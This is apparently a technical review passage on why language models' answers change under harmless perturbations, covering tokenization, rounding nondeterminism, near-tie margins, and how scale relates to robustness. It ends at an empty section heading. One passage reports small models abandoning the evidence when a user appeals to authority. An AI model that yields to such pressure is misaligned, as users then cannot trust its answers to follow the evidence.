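Marking should depend on what an answer means, but an LLM judge needs checking too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two judges chose the better of two responses to each of ten questions, under two equivalent sets of instructions. One judge made the same choice under both sets on eight questions, and the other on seven. Ten questions is a small sample, and choosing between two responses is harder than comparing an answer with a known solution, so these figures don't contradict the high agreement between the judge and the students in Hua and colleagues'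 experiment. But they show that a tester should keep the judge's instructions fixed and grade some answers by hand. A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input and instructions, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) includes that variation when estimating the uncertainty of a ranking.

For estimating one model's score, adding new questions usually helps more than repeating the same ones. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's margin of error by only 14%. They recommend two or three runs to measure the variation, with the rest of the budget spent on more problems. Their models ran at a setting that makes answers less random than usual, so repetition may help more at more typical settings.

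Repetition helps more when a tester compares two models on the same questions, because the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out and more of the remaining uncertainty comes from variation between runs. In Wang's example, which uses the 164 problems in HumanEval, two models' overall scores have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing their results question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Measuring flips in individual answers takes many runs per question.

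Every score and difference should come with an uncertainty interval that accounts for related questions. If a test words each of 100 questions in ten ways, the 1,000 results are not independent, because a model that fails one version of a question is likely to fail others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Zhou and colleagues found that treating repeated runs as new problems made the intervals about half as wide as they should be. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in their ranking were too close to separate.

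Comparing many models creates more chances for a false winner. Six models form 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, 15 independent comparisons at the usual 5% error rate would produce at least one false winner 54% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as matching results question by question. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software tool for such comparisons, applied this correction to one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant.

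## Why do harmless changes alter a model's answer?

When a harmless change alters a model's answer, the model was usually already close to choosing a different one. Odd spelling, unfamiliar wording, and rounding errors in the computer that runs the model all disturb the calculation behind an answer. Experiments on open-weight models demonstrate each of these effects, but not how much each contributes in ordinary use.

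### A typo changes the pieces a model receives

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model then looks up a list of numbers that represents each token. Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary from a large sample of text. One common method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the neighboring pieces that occur together most often, so common words end up as single tokens while rare words stay in pieces.

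A tokenizer might have a single token for "journey" but split "jorney" into "j", "or" and "ney", so one missing letter gives the model three tokens in place of a familiar one. The effect depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tokenizer trained on web pages is more likely to have a token for the common typo "teh" than one trained on carefully edited text.

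A typo changes both the letters and the tokens, so we can't tell from its effect alone which change matters. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, kept the text identical and changed only how it was split into tokens. The word "time", for example, can be one token, two tokens such as "t" and "ime", or four single letters. They split prompts at random into valid tokens, and also into single characters, across 27 languages and six tasks. The table shows the average relative drop in performance compared with the usual tokens.

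| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Splitting text into tokens in an unusual way normally makes a prompt longer, which could itself lower a model's score. But on a science test, most of the drop in score remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits that kept the number of tokens within 5% of the original.

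Tokenization alone can therefore cause errors, but it may explain little of the damage from typos in English. English scores were comparatively stable in this experiment, and earlier work found that models handle English text well even when it is split into tokens in unusual ways. The experiment also changed tokens throughout the prompt, while a typo affects only one word.

A misspelled word usually still helps the model. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, the experiment on French text, measured how far the correct option scored ahead of the best wrong one, then deleted the misspelled words and measured again. On average, all six models did better with the misspelled words than without them. But among answers that had changed from right to wrong, two of the Gemma models did better without the misspelled words. Part of that reversal is a selection effect, since these are the cases in which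 the misspelling happened to do the most harm.

### Unfamiliar wording weakens the signal of truth

Rewording can also make a sentence less like the text a model was trained on. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects how well a model's internal state separates true statements from false ones. They used ten open models and four sets of statements, which they altered with typos, stray punctuation, translation and the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*.

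They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens that actually occur, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is only a stand-in for how often similar text appeared in training, but Haller and colleagues checked this link on OLMo, a model whose training data is public. They found that statements with low perplexity contained word sequences more common in that data.

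They then trained two small classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations, and also asked the model directly whether each statement was true. They scored each method by how often it rated a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods scored at least 0.96 on simple factual statements but got worse as perplexity rose. On MMLU, scores fell at a similar rate when they kept only the questions the model had answered correctly. A correct answer to a benchmark question is therefore weak evidence that the model would still recognize the same fact in unfamiliar wording.

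Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Translation into French and Spanish barely raised perplexity but weakened the signal more than the other changes did. The most familiar topics also weren't always the most robust. The signal fell sharply for US history but fell less for electrical engineering, which started with higher perplexity. Haller and colleagues measured an internal signal, so the link between its decline and changed answers is an inference.

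*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options in an English science test, and a small model changed 149 answers from right to wrong and 102 from wrong to right. Some correct options had originally been short, common terms such as "mutualism", and lost that advantage when reworded. Rewording was more likely to help in Spanish, where the translated options were often wordy. The examples suggest that models favor familiar phrasing, but they don't prove it, because rewording an option can also change its length and precision.

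### How a disturbance spreads through the layers

A model processes tokens in a series of layers, each of which updates the numbers that represent every token. A change in those numbers at the start can shrink or grow as it passes through the layers.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, studied this problem in three small open models. They took 677 school math problems and either replaced the characters' names or changed the format of the numbers, such as from "$5" to "5 dollars". These changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 45.1% of problems for Mistral-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

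To trace the effect of a change through the model, the researchers converted the numbers at each layer into a prediction of the next token and compared the predictions for the original and altered problems. In Mistral, the difference at layer 4 was about 1.7 times as large for problems whose answers flipped as for those whose answers stayed the same, and by the last layer it was 9.9 times as large. Some of this growth is inevitable, because a flipped answer must differ at the end. The early gap is more informative, and in all three models the predictions diverged at earlier layers for flipped problems than for the others. But no internal measure predicted flips well. The best scored 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5.

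Han and colleagues also copied numbers from the original run into the altered run, one layer at a time. This restored the correct answer in 43 of the 60 failures for Llama, 3 of 60 for Mistral and none of 60 for Qwen. They infer that the disturbance passes through a few critical layers in Llama but spreads more widely in the other two. Models of similar size can therefore give wrong answers for different internal reasons.

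How much damage a perturbation appears to do depends on the measure used. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds of change to 300 Wikipedia passages and tested four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models. The table shows results for the smallest GPT-2 model at a perturbation rate of 30%. The first measure is the number of edits needed to turn the model's original output into its new one, divided by the length of the longer output. The second is a score for how poorly the model predicts each next token, and it averaged 3.9 on the original text.

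| Perturbation | Change in output | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.6 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.4 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.4 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.0 |

Random characters changed the output most, but random tokens caused the largest prediction error. When Chan and colleagues raised the share of random characters from 30% to 50%, the output changed more but the prediction error fell.

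The comparison between model families was just as mixed. With random tokens, prediction error rose less in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, although one measure of the GPT-2 models' internal state changed more. With shuffled tokens, prediction error rose more in the GPT-2 models. Chan and colleagues conclude that their results do not support a uniform ranking of the two families. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and random tokens destroy meaning, so the experiment is more useful for learning how to measure robustness than for learning how current models handle harmless changes.

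### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model's answer can change even when the prompt stays the same. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 0.2, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 55% at a temperature of 1 and 60% at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the higher-scoring token.

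A model set to a temperature of zero should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds 4 and 4 first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

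The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch affects how the software divides up long sums, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by the AI developer Thinking Machines. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The company rejects the common explanation that the processor's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

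Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When Thinking Machines replaced the software routines with ones that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence that the differences arose because batch size affected the order of addition. The new routines were slower, however. A separate speed test took 42 seconds with them and 26 seconds without them.

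Rounding can also affect scores. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model, accuracy on a 30-question math competition had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the combinations, which is fewer than three answers. On a test of 500 math problems, the standard deviation was one point. Using more precise arithmetic, with 32 bits for each number instead of 16, removed the variation on the competition and nearly all of it on the larger test.

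### Near-ties turn small disturbances into flips

A rounding error is tiny, so it can change a token only if two candidates have almost the same score. Yuan and colleagues describe a model choosing between "know" and "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% on one setup, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another.

Let m be the leader's margin over the runner-up. If a disturbance changes the leader's score by a and the runner-up's by b, the runner-up overtakes when:

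b − a > m

Suppose the two highest scores are 5.00 and 4.98, a margin of 0.02. A disturbance that lowers the leader by 0.01 and raises the runner-up by 0.02 would reverse their order. If the runner-up had started at 3.00, the same disturbance would have left the order unchanged.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* by running the same models in two 16-bit number formats that round differently. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, wrote different text in the two formats for 59 of 100 school math problems. Where the texts split, the median margin between the top two tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two were exactly tied. At comparable points in the texts that stayed the same, the median margin was 5.9. The rounding error accumulated through the layers was similar in both groups, so the difference in margin explains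 why only some of the texts changed.

Recalculating the final scores more precisely whenever the margin was below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps, raised the share of identical texts by up to 36 percentage points, although it did nothing for some models.

Once one token changes, the model generates everything after it from different text, though the final answer may still be the same. On a programming test, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code in both formats for only 26% of problems, but for 98% of problems the two versions either both passed the tests or both failed. On school math, however, the final answer changed between right and wrong for 19% of problems.

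Near-ties also explain most of the flips from light typos. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* sorted the answers that each model got right on the original French text by the margin between the two most probable options. The quarter with the smallest margins contained between 63% and 97% of the flips from right to wrong, depending on the model and the amount of noise. It would have contained about 25% if margins didn't matter.

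One of its examples shows how small disturbances add up. Qwen3-14B had to divide 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again. Removing some of the accents from the question changed the probability of the correct answer, 300, but the model still chose it. After one more edit, it chose a wrong answer.

A model's uncertainty can therefore indicate which answers a harmless change is likely to alter. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested this on medical models that answer questions about images. It measured uncertainty as how widely a model spread its probability over the possible answers in a single run. When answers from one fine-tuned model were paired so that one had changed under rewording and the other hadn't, the one that changed had the higher uncertainty in 82% of pairs.

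A near-tie between two answers is only part of the explanation, because something must have caused the near-tie. A large disturbance can also change the answer even when the margin is wide, which may be why half-misspelled questions do much more harm than lightly misspelled ones. Near-ties also can't explain errors that recur in every run, such as most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Google's exam.

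### Why some models are more robust than others

Models differ in their tokenizers, training data and post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Most comparisons can't separate the effects of these differences because commercial models differ in all three at once. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models for *TokSuite*, each with about one billion parameters and a different tokenizer, but with the same design, starting values and mix of training data.

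Researchers tested 14 models on simple questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers had altered the questions in realistic ways, for example by typing Turkish on an English keyboard, which turns "ş" into "s". Two unusual tokenizers were substantially more robust than the standard kind. One of them, ByT5, represents all text as bytes instead of learning a vocabulary of words and word parts, so a typo changes only a byte or two. All the models struggled with unusual character formatting and technical notation.

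These results suggest that unfamiliar tokens do more harm than small ones. ByT5 succeeded in *TokSuite* with a model that had learned from bytes throughout its training. Ghosh and Jyothi did damage by cutting text into single characters, but their model had learned from larger pieces.

The models didn't all learn from the same amount of text. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, but some tokenizers fit more text into a token than others, so the ByT5 model learned from about 100 gigabytes and the one with Gemma-2's tokenizer from 471 gigabytes. More training text therefore can't explain ByT5's advantage. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size or length of training. Their experiment shows that a tokenizer can make a model more robust, but because the models were small and had no post-training, it can't show how much of the difference between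 two commercial assistants comes from their tokenizers.

The evidence on training data is indirect. Haller and colleagues found that the signal of truth weakened much faster in some models than in others, but those models differed in more than their training data. There appears to be no equivalent of *TokSuite* that varies only the training data and measures robustness to harmless changes.

Further training can make the same model much more robust to rewording. In the medical experiment, rewording flipped 74% of the original model's predictions, but only 13% after fine-tuning aimed at this weakness. Researchers have suggested that ordinary post-training has a similar effect and is the reason assistants tolerate unusual tokenization in English, but this is a conjecture. None of these experiments explains why DeepSeek-V4-Flash was so much less robust than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on APEX-Agents.

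## Does robustness come with scale?

Larger models are usually more robust than smaller ones from the same family, and models give steadier answers on tasks they do well. However, size predicts robustness poorly when the models come from different developers. Even on tasks where a model is right 97% of the time, harmless changes alter some of its answers.

### Four kinds of scale

People who call a model "bigger" may mean that it has more parameters, took more computing power to train, scores higher on general tests of ability, or is just newer.

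These four usually rise together, but not always. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs more compute than one with 70 billion if it is trained on ten times as much text. Even the number of parameters is ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek v3.2 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Release date is the least specific of the four, because a newer model may differ in training data, design and post-training as well as size, as *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) points out.

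Most experiments on robustness compare models with different numbers of parameters. The cleanest ones compare sizes within a family, a set of models that one developer builds in a similar way, although the larger models usually take more compute to train as well. *AgentPerturb* (Xu et al.) compared general capability with robustness and found only weak correlations. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose slowly with release date. Few experiments vary training compute alone, although *TokSuite* considered the length of training.

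### Does mastering a task make a model stable?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness follows from skill at a task, because a question that is easy for a model stays easy however it is presented. This fits the evidence that most flips start from near-ties.

The study tested nine open models on six datasets, ranging from film reviews to label positive or negative (IMDB) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). It ran 100 items from each dataset in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings, two or four worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures.

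Output consistency requires a model to give the same answer in all 24 configurations. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, and consistency rose with accuracy.

Accuracy here means skill at one task, which is different from all four kinds of scale. The result favors larger or newer models only to the extent that they do better at that task.

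Some link between accuracy and consistency is unavoidable, because a model that is almost always right has few chances to change its answer. If a model's average accuracy over K configurations is a, it gives K(1 − a) wrong answers per question on average. The share of questions with at least one wrong answer can't be larger than that, so:

share of questions right in every configuration ≥ 1 − K(1 − a)

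A model that averages 97% accuracy across 24 configurations may answer as few as 28% of questions correctly in all of them, because each error could fall on a different question. At 99.9% accuracy, that minimum rises to 97.6%, so a model with near-perfect accuracy must also be highly consistent.

To answer this objection, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how consistent each model would be if its errors fell at random. A model with 97% accuracy would get an example right in all 24 configurations 48% of the time (0.97 to the 24th power). On IMDB, the models' random baselines were between 33% and 54%, while their actual consistency was between 81% and 94%. On BoolQ, the models beat the baseline by an average of 63 points.

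The comparison shows that errors aren't spread randomly across examples, but the baseline is calculated as if every example were equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 94 out of 100 reviews right and guesses on the other six. It gets about half of those six right, so its accuracy is 97% and its consistency is 94%, which equals the best consistency on IMDB. Beating the baseline therefore shows that a model is consistent on the examples it has mastered, but not that it becomes more consistent on the others as it improves.

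### What the same data show about easy tasks

The IMDB results also show that models can be quite unstable even on an easy task. All nine models were 95% to 97% accurate, but each changed its answer in at least one configuration on 6% to 19% of the reviews. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since both temperature settings left some randomness in the answers, though that makes little difference to a user who needs the same answer every time.

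Two models with almost the same accuracy can also differ greatly in consistency. On BoolQ, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B were one point apart in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. A 22-point gap on 100 questions is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama 4 Scout was less accurate than GPT-OSS-20B on BoolQ, at 88%, but more consistent. It beat its random baseline by 70 points, which puts its consistency at about 75%.

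The 92.4% figure mostly reflects the contrast between easy and hard datasets, so it obscures such differences. On IMDB, accuracy varied by only two points between models, while consistency varied by 13. Accuracy therefore predicts which tasks a model can do consistently better than it predicts which of two similar models is more consistent.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar pattern in ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables that also covers commercial models. Across its ten datasets, average performance and robustness correlated at 0.91. But on FinQA, a set of financial questions, the weakest of the 14 models, Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest robustness, scoring 4% for accuracy and 63% for robustness. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate, scored 47% and 59%. ToRR's measure also counts a model as robust when it fails consistently.

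The paper concludes that researchers may not need to put as much effort into robustness, because it will improve as models master more tasks. The evidence is too narrow to support that advice. The experiment included no commercial models or agent tasks and used only mild changes to the prompt. An agent that is good at a task can still fail when a document contains a false figure.

Other experiments support the link between skill and stability. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found that prompts with higher average performance also gave steadier results when their style changed. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared accuracy on an instruction with success on all ten versions of it. For instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88% and Qwen3-32B from 83% to 40%. Qwen3-32B's larger drop is partly due to compounding, since a lower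 accuracy falls further when a model must succeed ten times. If errors were independent, the scores would have fallen to about 66% and 16%.

### Larger models in the same family

Faghih and colleagues isolated the effect of parameter count more cleanly by testing six sizes of Qwen3. They measured the percentage of questions on which a model's result for the original wording differed from its most common result across all the wordings. The table shows these percentages for two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics.

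| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 | 21.9 | 17.7 | 23.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 | 15.7 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 14 billion | 16.3 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.0 | 13.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 |

Larger models were generally steadier, but the improvement stopped at 14 billion parameters on three of the four tests. The smallest model looks stable on SimpleQA because it got every original question wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 94% of GSM8K's school math questions correctly in their original wording, but its results changed with the wording on 16.5% of them.

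Ghosh and Jyothi found that size can improve robustness even when it doesn't improve accuracy. On math problems in several languages, models with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored 44% to 45% when the text was split into tokens the usual way. When the researchers split it at random, the smallest model lost 21% of its score and the largest lost 16%. Across all their tasks, most of the gain in robustness came between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

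Accuracy stayed the same, so skill at the task can't explain that improvement. Similarly, the larger of the two GPT-OSS models was much more consistent on BoolQ at almost the same accuracy. These results support the idea that robustness improves with scale, but they count against the idea that it depends almost entirely on how well a model does the task.

The trend within families has exceptions. In the synonym experiment by Kostić and colleagues, larger models tended to lose more points on MMLU than smaller ones. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' answers still follow the evidence when a user appeals to authority. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, scored 54.2% with or without the pressure. The versions with 1 and 4 billion parameters fell to zero under pressure, while some larger models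 did better. A small model's score may hold steady under pressure only because what the user says has little effect on its answers.

### Size across different families

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models on office work. They built four tasks from 420 software problems: summarizing support cases, summarizing chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details from a request. They then changed the spelling or tone, the order of the prompt's parts, the output format or the language.

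The robustness score ranges from 0 to 100. For three of the tasks, GPT-4.1 judged whether the content of a reply had changed and, if so, whether its quality had changed too. The score is 100 minus the percentage of replies that changed in both content and quality, so an improvement lowers the score as much as a decline does.

The researchers also ran each unchanged prompt twice to measure ordinary variation. Their overall score includes that baseline, so models that vary little between runs score higher. The table instead compares each model's baseline with its average score over the five kinds of perturbation.

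| Model | Unchanged prompt | Perturbed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 93.9 | 87.5 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 93.0 | 82.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.5 | 84.9 | 8.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 12.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.3 | 76.4 | 18.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.5 | 72.4 | 21.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 98.3 | 87.5 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8 | 64.9 | 27.9 |

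In all three families with more than one size, the larger model was more robust. GPT-5.2 came out four months after the two smaller GPT-5 models, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Size predicted robustness much less well across families. Ministral 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of parameters, but perturbations lowered Llama's score by 28 points and Ministral's by 11. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma also lost fewer points than Llama. Bogavelli and colleagues attribute such gaps to training and design, though they didn't test either separately.

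They also stress that Ministral beat GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. This result is weaker because Ministral's overall lead was 2.1 points, while GPT-OSS-120B's score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across five runs. GPT-OSS-120B also lost slightly less relative to its own baseline than Ministral did. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Ministral uses. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that such models are generally more sensitive to prompts than ordinary models from the same family, so their total parameter count may overstate how robust they should be.

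GPT-4.1 wrote most of the test material and acted as judge, which may have helped it come second overall. All the reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Neither problem explains the gap between the two 8-billion-parameter models.

### Size helps with some mistakes more than others

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested whether models could finish a math solution that someone else had started badly. An agent faces the same problem when it continues work from an earlier step or another system. The researchers gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to GSM8K problems, in both correct and altered versions, using 100 problems for each kind of alteration.

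In one example, a boy with 14 buttons receives three times as many from a friend. The altered solution gave his new total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini used that figure and reached a wrong answer. In a different problem, Gemini 3 Flash called a similar error a typo and corrected it.

The researchers divided each model's accuracy with altered steps by its accuracy with correct steps, then fitted a line to show how this ratio changed with size. The slope is the average gain in the ratio for each tenfold increase in parameters.

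| Alteration | Average loss | Loss for Ministral 3B | Loss for GPT-5.2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 18.0 points | 58 | 7 | 0.194 |
| Changed units | 8.6 | 33 | 8 | 0.065 |
| Skipped steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0 | 0.031 |
| False claim about the author's view | 2.8 | 7 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 0.4 | 6 | 0 | 0.006 |

Model size made a large difference for arithmetic errors but almost none for extra steps. Most of the small models already ignored the irrelevant material, so larger ones had almost no room to improve.

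Changed units seem to lower scores at every model size, but some of the drop may come from the marking. The altered steps gave a correct quantity in a different unit, such as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many questions didn't specify a unit for the answer, so a model could lose points for a correct answer in seconds.

The slopes are uncertain because developers don't publish the sizes of commercial models. The researchers used estimates for five of the 13 models, including 2 trillion parameters for GPT-5.2. The main result for arithmetic errors doesn't depend on those estimates. Among the open models, the ratio rose from 0.28 at 3 billion parameters to between 0.64 and 0.70 at 8 billion and 0.95 at 109 billion, but was 0.92 at 675 billion and 0.94 at 685 billion. Nearly all the improvement came below about 100 billion parameters, which a straight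 line doesn't show.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that, without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust to deliberate attacks either.

### Does the unreliable region shrink or move?

Even if every new model is more robust on old tasks, users may not get more reliable results. Once a model can write short programs, people ask it for longer ones. If they keep moving to tasks at the edge of what it can do, they will keep getting unstable answers.

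Answers are least stable at that edge because the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Suppose a model has a chance p of answering each of four versions of a question correctly, and the results are independent. The chance that it gets some right and some wrong is:

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly in each of four wordings, independently, the chance that it gets some wordings right and others wrong is 88% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.9 and 4% when p is 0.99. It is also 4% when p is 0.01, because the model then fails almost every time. Instability is therefore highest when p is 0.5. Faghih and colleagues found a similar pattern: the gap between accuracy on the original wording and the share of questions a model got right in every wording was widest for models of middling accuracy.

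On a fixed set of problems, this middle region shrinks as models get larger. *ReSI-Math* (2026) identified the problems near the limit of what each of three models from one family could solve. It found 69 for the 2-billion-parameter model, 32 for the 4-billion model and 28 for the 8-billion model.

Users of a more reliable model may still have as many unreliable tasks as before if they give it harder work. Suppose a company gives a model 100 tasks, of which it always completes 80 and completes the other 20 half the time. A newer model completes all 100 every time. If the company keeps the same work, it no longer has any unreliable tasks. If it replaces 20 of the easy tasks with harder ones that the new model completes half the time, it gets more valuable work done but still has 20 unreliable tasks to check.

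Many uses don't change in this way. A company that sorts customer emails into ten categories will probably need the same sorting next year, and a better model should do it more consistently. The argument applies more to open-ended assistants and agents, where users decide how much to ask for. It is also about how people behave, and none of these experiments measured how quickly people move to harder tasks.

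McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, provide evidence for both sides. Working mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, they compared successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model completed it in at least two runs, then measured how often the model succeeded on those tasks.

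Newer models could do more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and the additional tasks tended to be harder. They also succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could do on every benchmark except a medical test. However, later models were still inconsistent on some of the tasks they could do.

These results compare models by release date, and they come from repeated runs without perturbations. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and in some runs the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct. A user who has to rely on the first answer would see more failures.

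### Are the easier tasks safe?

The idea of a moving region is only partly right, because it assumes that a model becomes reliable on easier problems as it learns to solve harder ones. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) tested models on pairs of problems, one harder than the other. Its consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easier problem, given that it has solved the harder one. GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.2% on average and GPT-3.5 Turbo 86.8%, so the stronger model was more consistent but still failed some easier problems after solving the harder ones. Much newer models still make mistakes on Google's exam of questions that people find easy.

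A model's difficulty ratings don't identify the safe tasks either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added misleading, irrelevant details to problems from a graduate economics exam, which lowered the chance of a correct answer by an average of 12.6 percentage points. The drop was 21.4 points on problems that a model had solved at least half the time without the added details, partly because accuracy can't fall much on problems a model already fails. The details did the most harm on problems that the models rated as easy.

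This is weaker evidence against Ashury-Tahan and colleagues than it first appears. Except on the hardest problems, the models' difficulty ratings barely matched their success rates, so they had not necessarily mastered the problems they rated easy. Solving a problem half the time is not mastery either. But the result does show that a user shouldn't trust a model more because it rates a task easy.

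### What result would decide between the two views?

A test that could settle the question would run several generations of models on two sets of tasks. One set would stay fixed, and the other would be sampled anew each year from what users ask for, including long agent tasks. Testers would apply the same perturbations to both sets, repeat every run, and measure the share of tasks that each model completed correctly every time.

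If that share rose on both sets, robustness would be improving with progress in the way that matters to users. If it rose on the fixed tasks but stayed level on the new ones, unreliability would be shifting to newer tasks. If it leveled off below the required standard even on the fixed tasks, skill and scale alone would not be enough to meet that standard. To find out which kind of scale was responsible, researchers would also need to compare models that differ in only one kind.

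Such a test would require 299 successes in a row to establish with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to establish that it is below 0.1%. This is because a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 299 independent tasks without an error.

The evaluation group METR faces the same difficulty in measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why it doesn't report the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time. That would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. METR also notes that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents did worse on messier ones, so even a 99% success rate on such a test might not hold in an ordinary office.

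## Which methods improve robustness, and do the gains carry over?

Developers and users can reduce an existing model's errors by training it on altered questions, cleaning up its input, letting it reason for longer or combining several answers. Some of the gains extend to changes the method was not designed for. But much of the improvement often comes from ordinary training or reasoning that raises accuracy in general, and none of these methods makes a model right every time.

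### Training on perturbed examples

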